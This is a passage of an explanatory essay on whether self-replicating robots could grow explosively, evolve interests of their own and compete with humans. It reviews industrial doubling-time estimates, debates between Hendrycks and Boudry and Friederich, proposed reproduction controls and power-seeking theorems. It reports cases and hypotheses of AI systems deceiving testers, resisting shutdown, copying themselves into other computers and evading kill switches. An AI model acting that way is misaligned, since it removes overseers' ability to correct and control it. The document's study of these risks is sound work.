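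Both methods also measure machines in dollars, and prices can be a poor guide to physical capacity. On paper, Ireland's economy could double in 0.6 years, because multinational companies report profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere, so Binder leaves it out of his average. Other countries' figures probably contain smaller distortions of the same kind. A shoe company that earns a million dollars from its brand could not have made a million dollars' worth of lathes instead. Binder's calculation avoids the worst of this problem by following each industry separately, which is a good reason to prefer it to a single ratio for all manufacturing.

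The doubling times in Binder's table apply only once machinery has risen from about 1% of American output, its share today, to 17%. He therefore expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and two more to double again. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly objected that Binder's whole approach shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

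### If the doublings get shorter

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% each time total installed capacity has doubled, so it halves after just over three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became half as expensive to make. The same effort would then produce twice as many robots, so their growth rate would double.

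If the first doubling takes a year, going from one million robots to eight billion takes:

| Time for each doubling | Total years |
|---|---|
| Always six years | 78 |
| Always one year | 13 |
| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 8.3 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.7 |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2.0 |

In the 5.7-year case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the next three take about six weeks each. The final doubling adds four billion robots in about three weeks. It is hard to believe anyone could open mines and build power stations that quickly, and doubling times, like Ord's generation times, probably have a minimum. If no doubling could take less than six months, the total would rise to eight years.

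The learning curves may also be too favourable. Robots could become cheap while mines and power stations stayed expensive, and growth would then depend on whichever of these improved most slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that this is a big uncertainty.

Even the first million capable robots would take a few years to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months from a small base, while production of robot arms, an established industry, doubles about every eight years.

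Denain and Rivière imagine that humanoids suddenly become useful at the end of 2027 and that buyers want as many as they can get. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Robots also need precision gearboxes to turn a motor's speed into force. The world makes enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if they aren't used for anything else. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, so their estimate covers only the slow start, before such robots could speed up production.

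During the Second World War, American fighter plane production went from growing by 25% a year to nearly tripling each year, or doubling about every eight months. This was possible partly because the country converted car factories to military production. A whole economy has no other factories to convert, so it might not be able to grow as fast as the production of a single product.

So far, economic statistics show nothing like an explosion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that might reveal one, and in July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

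### Delays, power and ore

Construction delays matter much more when growth is fast. If equipment starts work only after a delay of *τ* years, the growth rate falls from *g* to the value of *h* that satisfies *h* = *g* × *e*^(−*hτ*). A three-month delay lengthens a 14-month doubling time to 16 months, and a six-week doubling time to about twelve weeks. Beyond a certain point, making machines more productive hardly speeds up growth, because most of the doubling time is spent waiting for new machines to start work.

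Better methods can speed up growth only to a point. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers an economy without the offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers, and with cheaper machines that wear out sooner in place of durable ones. This economy also uses production methods from as early as 1947, which needed more labour and less machinery and would make sense again if labour were nearly free. He estimates that with all these changes, the economy could double in four to eight months.

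Energy may be a tighter limit. A LessWrong commenter objected that *The Industrial Explosion* may greatly underestimate the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory, because making the panels takes energy. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a power system made of today's solar panels needs about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it. This would lengthen the doubling time of his improved economy from about seven months to 17. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but building four times today's stock of buildings and equipment would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate.

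Binder thinks that better panels could nearly remove this limit. In his design, machines would unroll a thin plastic film across the ground and replace it after a year. He calculates that such a power system could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories and delays. The calculation is careful, but nobody has built the system. It needs a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests would have to last a year. Binder also notes that chips and robots have longer supply chains, which might well double more slowly than the power supply.

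Whether the world has enough ore for eight billion robots depends on the size of the economy they would be part of. Working round the clock, they would put in about as many hours as 35 billion full-time employees, roughly ten times the present human workforce, so the economy might be about ten times the size of today's. Iron and aluminium would be plentiful at that scale. Copper would be harder to get, since the average ore mined has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that miners in a tenfold economy would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, which would require over three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

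However, most wiring and motors can use aluminium instead, though they would need to be somewhat larger. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that even much higher costs would slow growth only slightly. The supply of ore therefore probably wouldn't prevent the 13 doublings, although it could become a serious obstacle soon afterwards.

Waste heat would be the next limit. At Binder's figure of one kilowatt each, eight billion robots would themselves use eight terawatts, less than half of what humanity uses now. An economy ten times the size of today's might use 190 terawatts in all. Chaisson's threshold for warming the planet by 3°C is 4,800 terawatts. Energy use would reach that level after nearly five more doublings, or about five years at one doubling a year. Solar power on the ground would postpone this limit, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

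Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots on 5% of the sunlight that reaches it. They assume each robot would need only 100 watts, about as much as a human body. If each needed a kilowatt, the same sunlight would support 10 trillion.

### Permission and customers

These physical limits allow very fast growth, so governments and buyers might determine the actual rate. If every new plant needed a permit that took two years, the wait would lengthen a 14-month doubling time to about 26 months. A government could also refuse to issue permits.

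Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China could end up with a far larger industrial base. He concludes that "someone would say yes", since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer.

This argument is persuasive for robots and ordinary factories but less so for the whole network, because a permissive country would also need its own chip industry or access to someone else's. As long as the newest chips depend on ASML's machines, a few governments acting together could keep most of the world from starting. They would have to act before other countries copied the technology, and each would give up a great deal of money.

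Demand for so many machines is also uncertain. People currently consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and the one-year doubling time assumes that they reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months if they reinvested half. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore support at least three doublings of the whole economy, about as many as eight billion robots might require.

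After that, growth would need another motive. Binder suggests competition, as Moravec did with his robot companies. Suppose two countries start out equal and can each grow at 80% a year, compounded continuously. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that fears its rival may therefore keep expanding even after its country is prosperous. This kind of demand depends on politics and can't be predicted from an input-output table.

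### Flies, rats and gray goo

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can manipulate objects, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. At one doubling a week, the 13 doublings would take three months.

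Fruit flies show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But a fruit fly gets sugars and proteins ready-made from its food, just as the Cornell robots got their cubes from engineers, whereas a robot economy has to start with rock. Duckweed, a floating plant mentioned in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It can double its mass in under two days, but it doesn't have to melt iron or etch silicon, as a robot economy would.

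Living things grow fast partly because they are small. A commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied this to machinery, arguing that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. He calculated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks, and suggested that it could later build full-sized equipment. He acknowledged that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't scale this way.

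In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion copies, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of chemicals long before. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria of this kind might escape and reduce the living world to dust within days, a danger he called the "gray goo" problem.

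In 2004 Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers had no reason to build microscopic machines that could live in the wild. A fixed factory full of tiny machines, supplied with power and prepared chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient, and its parts, like those of a car plant, could not escape and breed. A replicator that could feed on whatever it found would be very difficult to design, so nobody would make one by accident. Somebody might still make one on purpose, and Drexler and Phoenix worried more about deliberate misuse, especially new weapons.

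Gray goo would also give off heat. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators consuming the living world slowly enough to warm it by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would give off more heat, making them easier to detect but leaving people less time to respond.

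## Would reproducing machines evolve interests of their own?

A robot population could double every year and still do what its owners wanted, as long as every copy kept the original's purposes. The third premise of the robotic singularity argument is that copies would not keep those purposes indefinitely. Alfred Marshall suggested in the 1860s that natural selection could change what later copies do without anyone intending it. Whether this would happen to robots depends on how they are copied and who decides which ones to copy.

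### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- *Variation*: individuals differ from one another.
- *Inheritance*: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- *Differences in reproduction*: some variants leave more offspring than others.

The conditions don't mention genes or even life, so robots could meet them, but the Cornell robots that stacked copies of themselves did not. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), an article on the ethics of evolving machines, points out that every copy was identical and there was no encoded design to inherit.

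Commercial robots meet all three conditions loosely. Manufacturers sell many models, base new ones on old ones, and make more of those that sell. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses web browsers as an example of evolution in this sense. Chrome spread because people liked it, while Internet Explorer fell out of use. Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

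Even reproduction may not be necessary. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* suggest that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. Kevin Warwick's machines that happen to be hard to switch off would be one such population.

Since so many things meet the conditions, meeting them reveals little about what will evolve. It matters much more who or what does the selecting. Suppose a warehouse robot has a software fault that makes it ignore its off switch:

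- Under *blind selection*, robots copy themselves and nobody supervises. Those that ignore the switch run longer and leave more copies, so the fault spreads.
- Under *selection by people*, buyers complain and the manufacturer withdraws the software. The fault disappears, unless it happens to make the robot more profitable and nobody notices the danger.
- Under *redesign by machines*, an AI system that designs the next model finds the fault and keeps or removes it, depending on that system's own goals.

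Only blind selection gives a reason to expect something like a survival instinct whatever the designers want.

### How long blind selection takes

Suppose one robot in a million has a change that lets it leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of changed to unchanged robots then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the changed robots to make up half the population, this ratio has to rise about a millionfold. The number of generations, *n*, is therefore:

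*n* = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390

A larger advantage makes an enormous difference:

| Extra copies per generation | Generations needed | Time if a generation lasts a year | Time if it lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 1,390 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 145 years | 5 months |
| 100% | 20 | 20 years | 20 days |

If the machines produced a new generation every year, a mutation with a 1% advantage that began to spread in the seventh century would only now be reaching half the population. Most such mutations would die out by chance while they were still rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that in a population of steady size, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established.

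Hendrycks expects machines to evolve far faster than living things, with several generations of AI in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would allow about two and a half seconds for each. Small programs could reproduce that quickly, but factories can't build robots nearly that fast. A robot's control software could go through many generations while its body stayed the same, so robots might evolve new behaviour long before new bodies.

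However, selection can't act on an advantage until it makes a difference. A robot that is slightly better at finding electricity, for example, gains nothing from this until it needs to recharge. Testing the software in a simulation would be quicker, but it would select for software that works in the simulation, not necessarily in the real world.

Blind selection on small advantages is therefore too slow to reshape robot hardware within a lifetime. It could matter much sooner for software, or for a trait with a very large advantage.

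### Competition as a breeder of selfish machines

Hendrycks doesn't rely on robots breeding in the wild. He thinks competition between companies, and between countries, already provides the selection.

Suppose several companies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to run parts of their business. Most tell their agents never to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. That agent has more options, so on average it earns more, and rivals copy it or lose business. Companies can also easily switch off an agent that works by itself, but not one that their daily operations depend on, so more of the second kind survive. After months without an accident, companies drop human checks to save money. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will tend to deceive people, gain power and avoid being shut down, even if some developers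 build kinder ones.

He calls such agents selfish, but doesn't mean they have selfish thoughts. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this; it inherited the behavior from ancestors that left more offspring because they affected ants this way.

Animals sometimes help others, mainly relatives, who share their genes, and partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks argues that advanced AI would have neither reason to help people. Butler relied on the second reason when he predicted that machines would treat us well because they needed us, but Hendrycks expects that need to end.

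His definition of selfishness is too broad to support the whole conclusion. He counts behaviour as selfish if it helps an AI's information to spread at other people's expense, and says that an AI that takes someone's job often fits this description. A washing machine that put a laundress out of work would fit it too, but its owner could still switch it off. The robotic singularity argument depends on whether machines come to resist their owners. His main historical evidence is that AI developers moved from programs with readable rules, such as Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers accepted less understanding in return for better performance, which could make any selfish behaviour harder to spot, but it doesn't show that machines come to resist their owners.

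### Dogs, not wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes breeding by humans to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his prediction of selfishness relies on what blind selection has produced in the wild.

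People have, however, bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet all three conditions for evolution by selection, but selection works against aggression towards people.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Robots are an even clearer case, since a robot can't reproduce unless somebody lets it use a factory.

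Domesticated robots could still be very dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly select robots for killing. These robots would serve the army's interests and would not have acquired interests of their own.

The dispute with Hendrycks is therefore about whether competition would defeat the breeders' intentions. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set rules. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs helped to bankrupt the airline.

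But airline passengers risk dying in a crash themselves, so their choices reward safety. A company that buys a corner-cutting robot may profit while others are harmed. Buyers will select against dangerous robots only if they have to pay for the damage. Boudry and Friederich's argument does depend on liability law and strict regulation, which they admit are harder to design for AI than for aircraft because AI has so many uses and its workings are so obscure. They point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding heredity, but they also mention that potato varieties bred this way have often turned out poisonous, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

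### Can the breeders stay in charge?

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) defends their earlier paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and the three researchers agree that ecosystem scenarios are dangerous but disagree about how far away they are.

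They argue that selecting cows for milk doesn't affect farmers' ability to control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that has allowed people to control other species. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess computers more capable for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that a machine can become more capable without becoming more rebellious, but it is weak evidence about robots because a chess program can only choose chess moves. A robot that could predict what its supervisors would do would have far more opportunity to evade them.

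Another argument is that AI would have many breeders, because anyone can download and modify a model if its developer has released the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One user might select for attracting attention and another for getting past security filters. Boudry answers that thousands of people also bred dogs without a central plan, and that their differing tastes produced variety rather than one dominant type. He blames any harm on the people doing the selecting. That's a fair point about blame, but it doesn't reduce the harm if many people independently want machines that are good at evading controls.

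Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders can tell what they are selecting. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by how they behave in tests, and tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a type of robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours of work. An inspector who watches each robot for 100 hours will see nothing wrong with 99% of them. If a million such robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would still cause 200,000 dangerous incidents in that time.

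A machine might also behave well only while people are testing it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish machine that understood its situation would do this, but they call the explanation circular because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They are right that natural selection would not be the cause in that case. But the deception could have come from training, as Müller and colleagues note, and would still prevent breeders from selecting against it.

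### If some machines go feral

Animals go feral when they escape and start breeding without human control. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion about machines that do the same. They would expect AI systems to resist being switched off if many generations of them had competed on their own for survival and resources.

Programs have already evolved in this way inside closed computer systems. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. His first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Boudry lists deception and evolutionary arms races among the other results of such experiments. By contrast, he classes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system in which AI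 agents rewrite their own code, as breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring.

Trying to destroy feral machines could make them hardier, as antibiotics have done with bacteria. Suppose people remove half the ordinary machines in each generation but none of the resistant ones. The resistant machines then leave twice as many copies as the ordinary ones, and go from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. If people remove 90% of the ordinary machines, it takes about six. Removing every machine at the start could avoid the problem, because there may not be a resistant one yet.

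Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, which has never ended in catastrophe, and adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans wiped out several large animal species, but argues that feral machines would have to compete with domesticated ones working for us. A reader of his essay added in support that feral dogs still wag their tails and seldom bite because their ancestors were bred for friendliness, so machines descended from obedient ones might also stay fairly docile for some time.

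Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and broke into other computers to do it. They acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution. Selection can't act on copies that don't vary. Robots are further than software from reproducing outside human control, because a program can take over space on an existing computer, whereas a runaway robot would have to take over a supply chain.

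### Robots designed to evolve

Some roboticists want their machines to evolve. In the process Eiben and colleagues describe, each robot has a *genotype*, a digital file that specifies its design, and a *phenotype*, its physical body. A computer produces a new file by mixing the files of two parents or making random changes to one. 3D printers then make the body parts, and robot arms attach processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a stockpile. Laboratories in Cambridge, where the "mother robot" experiment took place, and Bristol have automated parts of this process. In 2021 Eiben's group thought robots that could reproduce and evolve with little human help would probably arrive within a decade.

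Such robots could adapt to places that designers can't easily reach, such as deep mines, damaged nuclear plants or other planets. But the engineers no longer design the robot. They design the process that designs it, and so have much less influence over the result. The researchers identify three risks:

- *Multiplication*: the robots reproduce so fast that they exhaust local space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips the fields.
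- *Maladaptation*: evolution finds a way to do the assigned task that harms people. Robots that need stone might dismantle houses, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. In extreme cases they might injure people who got in their way.
- *Domination*: the robots become superior to people and arrange our lives for us. They might do this kindly, as parents do for a child, but people would lose some of their freedom.

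Maladaptation is closest to the outcome in the third premise. The robots would still do their job, but they would have acquired tendencies that nobody chose and people would want to stop. Multiplication doesn't require evolution, since perfect clones could cause it.

None of this requires great intelligence. Eiben and colleagues note that many people find superintelligence implausible, and argue that evolving robots could do serious damage with only an animal's intelligence, because they have bodies and could work together in large numbers. Ants and wasps achieve a great deal by working together, despite their very small brains, and a swarm of locusts can cause a famine.

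Locusts show that unintelligent things can be destructive, but robots would be harder to supply than locusts, which turn leaves into more locusts. The evolving robots need ready-made processors and motors, so their numbers could grow only as fast as the supply of parts. Animal intelligence would be enough to cause a local disaster, but a plague that kept growing would need the whole industrial network that makes those parts, and running that network takes much more intelligence than an insect has.

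### Controlling how robots reproduce

As their main safeguard, Eiben and colleagues propose letting robots reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff there could count the robots, limit how many are made each day, and test new ones before release. They could also inspect each genotype and delete dangerous ones before any robot is built from them. A kill switch would stop all reproduction. Outside the centres, people could control the supply of an ingredient every robot needs, and give each robot a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

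They also suggest two measures that they trust less. Simulations might forecast how the robots would evolve, much as models forecast the weather, but current methods can't do this accurately. Designers could also give robots goals that make them unwilling to reproduce outside the centre. But goals can mutate like any other part of the genotype, so the centre would have to check that every new robot still had them.

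Robots might evolve ways round these controls. The researchers think it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce, and more likely that they would stop sharing data about what they were doing. They also worry that owners might grow fond of robots with big eyes or pleasant voices and give them extra power. Those features would then spread, and people might eventually be unable to bring themselves to use the kill switch. Some might feel that ending the robots' evolution was like killing a species, and that the robots deserved protection.

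Chip plants already act as reproduction centres of a sort, because robots can't reproduce without chips and people can monitor the few plants that make the most advanced ones. The proposal's weakness is that centres are hardest to supervise where evolving robots are most useful. Robots don't need to evolve in a factory that engineers can enter, but on an asteroid the centre would have to run without people and the kill switch would have to work by radio.

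Regulators would also need to know when a system had become evolvable enough to need such controls. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a formal "evolvability risk assessment" for this purpose, since a distinction between breeding and ecosystems is hard to enforce without a way to measure it.

### Copying without errors

A simpler precaution is to ensure that robots never inherit accidental changes. Living cells copy their DNA very accurately, and Boudry and Friederich quote an error rate of no more than about one in ten billion per pair of letters. A one-terabyte design file contains eight trillion bits, so copying it with the same error rate per bit would introduce about 800 errors.

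Computers can detect nearly all such errors. A standard program calculates a 256-bit "fingerprint" from the original file, and a robot accepts a copy only if its fingerprint matches. A randomly damaged file has about a one in 10^77 chance of matching. If a trillion robots each checked a trillion damaged files, the chance that even one got through would be about one in 10^53. Natural selection would therefore have practically no random mutations to act on.

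The check is part of the machinery, so a damaged robot might skip it. Several machines should therefore check each file independently, and the factory should not build from any file that fails. The check also covers only the stored design. *The Next Evolution*, the concluding chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, suggests that a parent machine could copy everything it had learned directly into its offspring's control system. Differences in experience would then be inherited even if every design file was perfect.

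Blind selection would remove the check very slowly. If robots that skipped it saved enough time to leave 0.01% more copies, they would take about 138,000 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population.

People could remove the check that rejects altered copies in an afternoon, and some would have reason to. A mining company might want its robots to adapt to a new ore body without waiting for engineers. An army might want robots that changed faster than the enemy's countermeasures. The operator of a distant colony might remove the check because radiation was damaging so many files that too many copies were rejected, although storing spare copies of the design would be a better solution. Researchers who study evolution need variation for their experiments.

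Most owners would want to keep the check, because random changes usually break things and a manufacturer can get improvements more cheaply by approving a new design and issuing a new fingerprint. Keeping the check makes accidental evolution unlikely in a well-run factory, and makes the question of who can approve new designs much more important.

### When machines approve the designs

If an AI system designs the next generation of robots, changes no longer have to be small, random or slow. Such systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, according to a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about the work on evolvable AI. When Taylor and Dorin wrote *The Next Evolution*, they knew of no serious scientific study of machines that design their own successors.

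Boudry and Friederich argue that an intelligent designer would weaken natural selection further, because it would choose changes with foresight. They doubt that a superintelligence would leave its own development to a blind process. Its robots would have whatever interests it gave them. If those interests differed from ours, the cause would be the designer's goals, which it might have acquired in training or by planning, without natural selection among robots.

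This is convincing for a single designer that controls all the factories. With many competing designers, selection could return, this time among the designers themselves. As with Moravec's robot companies, those that put everything into growth would come to control most of the factories, however much foresight each designer had. But there might be only a few competing networks of factories, since each would need its own mines and chip plants, and selection among so few depends heavily on luck. Selection would also be slow, because each generation would last as long as it took to double a whole industrial base.

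### Is there a machine phylum?

Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, so lineages seldom exchange genes once they have separated. A robot manufacturer, however, can copy a rival's gearbox, buy the same chips as everyone else and download a control program from a company that has never built a robot, so one robot can combine designs from several lineages. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection is much weaker when designs pass so freely between lineages.

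Bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated bacteria, yet biologists still sort them into phyla because enough genes pass from parent to offspring to trace their ancestry. Acquiring genes this way also doesn't stop bacteria from evolving in ways that harm us. Genes for antibiotic resistance spread faster because they can move between species. Software that made robots hard to switch off could similarly spread from one manufacturer's machines to another's. Machines' mixed ancestry is therefore a good objection to the word "phylum", but a poor reason to think that machines could never evolve harmful traits.

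Even if machines did evolve, they might not become a lineage separate from humans. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could merge into a single "evolutionary individual", as once-separate organisms did when the first complex cells formed. Butler had suggested a similar idea in his 1865 letter, which treated machines as extensions of the human body.

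"Machine phylum" remains a metaphor as long as people choose which designs to continue. "Breed" would be a better word for today's robots, since it implies that someone is choosing. "Phylum" would become nearly literal for a colony that built new machines only from its own designs and had no owner to approve the changes.

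## Would rivalry turn into open conflict?

A colony of robots that approved its own designs might well want land, metal or energy that people also want. The robotic singularity argument ends in open conflict only if the robots would also fight for these things instead of buying them, sharing them or looking elsewhere. Philosophers have mostly argued about what machines would want, while political scientists have spent decades studying why rivals fight, though their work was about states.

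### Means that suit almost any end

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reasons to pursue certain subgoals, such as getting more computing power and resources. He called these "basic AI drives", as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into instrumental convergence and listed means that would suit very different goals, including staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

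Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers, but would have to stop if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove potential threats, which might include people. If this is right, almost any goal would lead robots to compete with us, even if they had not evolved separate interests.

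In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him do most of what he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible to build a better brain first.

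Gallow tests the claim by imagining a superintelligence with random desires, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to please it. In a single decision between two options, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he does find three biases:

- It prefers choices that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations with three options, the probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.
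- It tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.
- It prefers choices that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, which appear on successive days, and the game ends when it takes one. It will take the first prize only one time in five.

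None of these is a drive to survive or to gather resources. Gallow describes a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which destroys it one time in six but otherwise lets it choose again. A bias towards further choices makes the machine more likely to play Russian roulette.

Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are random, since engineers would train it for some purpose. For self-reproducing robots, that purpose matters more than any general theorem about what machines would want. Robots built to make more robots need metal, energy and space, whether or not a machine built to calculate pi would seek the same things. It is unclear how far they would go to get these resources.

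### Counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents would actually pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, still stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

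Alexander Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. In their 2021 model, an agent has more power in situations from which it could, on average, do well under many possible goals. In a simplified version of the proof, an agent ends up either switched off or in one of five other states, which it can reach only by staying on. If each of the six states is equally likely to be its favourite, it prefers being switched off only one time in six. The full proof deals with whole paths through the states. Turner and colleagues swap the rewards between states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting goals favour each choice. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

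Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the switched-off state with 100 harmless ones, such as counting different flocks of sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave them. By the same counting argument, the agent will choose to stay in them forever 100 times out of 105. If that is correct, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. But if a sensible agent would see that the sheep states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original result is much weaker too.

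Thorstad also doubts that swapping an agent's values reveals anything about the values it is likely to have. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his preferences would make him a criminal, but his decency isn't luck, because his upbringing did not shuffle them. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he complains that these arguments assume machines wise enough to overpower humanity would fail to understand why they shouldn't.

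This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a machine could understand a moral rule without caring about it. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. But rejecting an outrageous plan in answer to a question is limited evidence of how a system would act during a long task, where a forbidden shortcut may look like a technical detail.

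In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim. If one position lets an agent bring about everything another would, and more, then an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. But real options often can't be ranked this way.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, because it will then certainly get something it likes. An agent that likes only one should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. So we can't say which option offers more power without knowing something about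 the agent's goals.

Tarsney adds that these difficulties matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Almost any agent would be tempted by the power to get whatever it wants, unless the risks were high or its life was already good. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. A robot population that kept doubling might start out in such a world and later have a good chance of nearly absolute power, so good behaviour while the robots were few would be weak evidence of how they would behave later.

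One party's power need not come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so willing to defer to each other that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

### Why rivals usually settle

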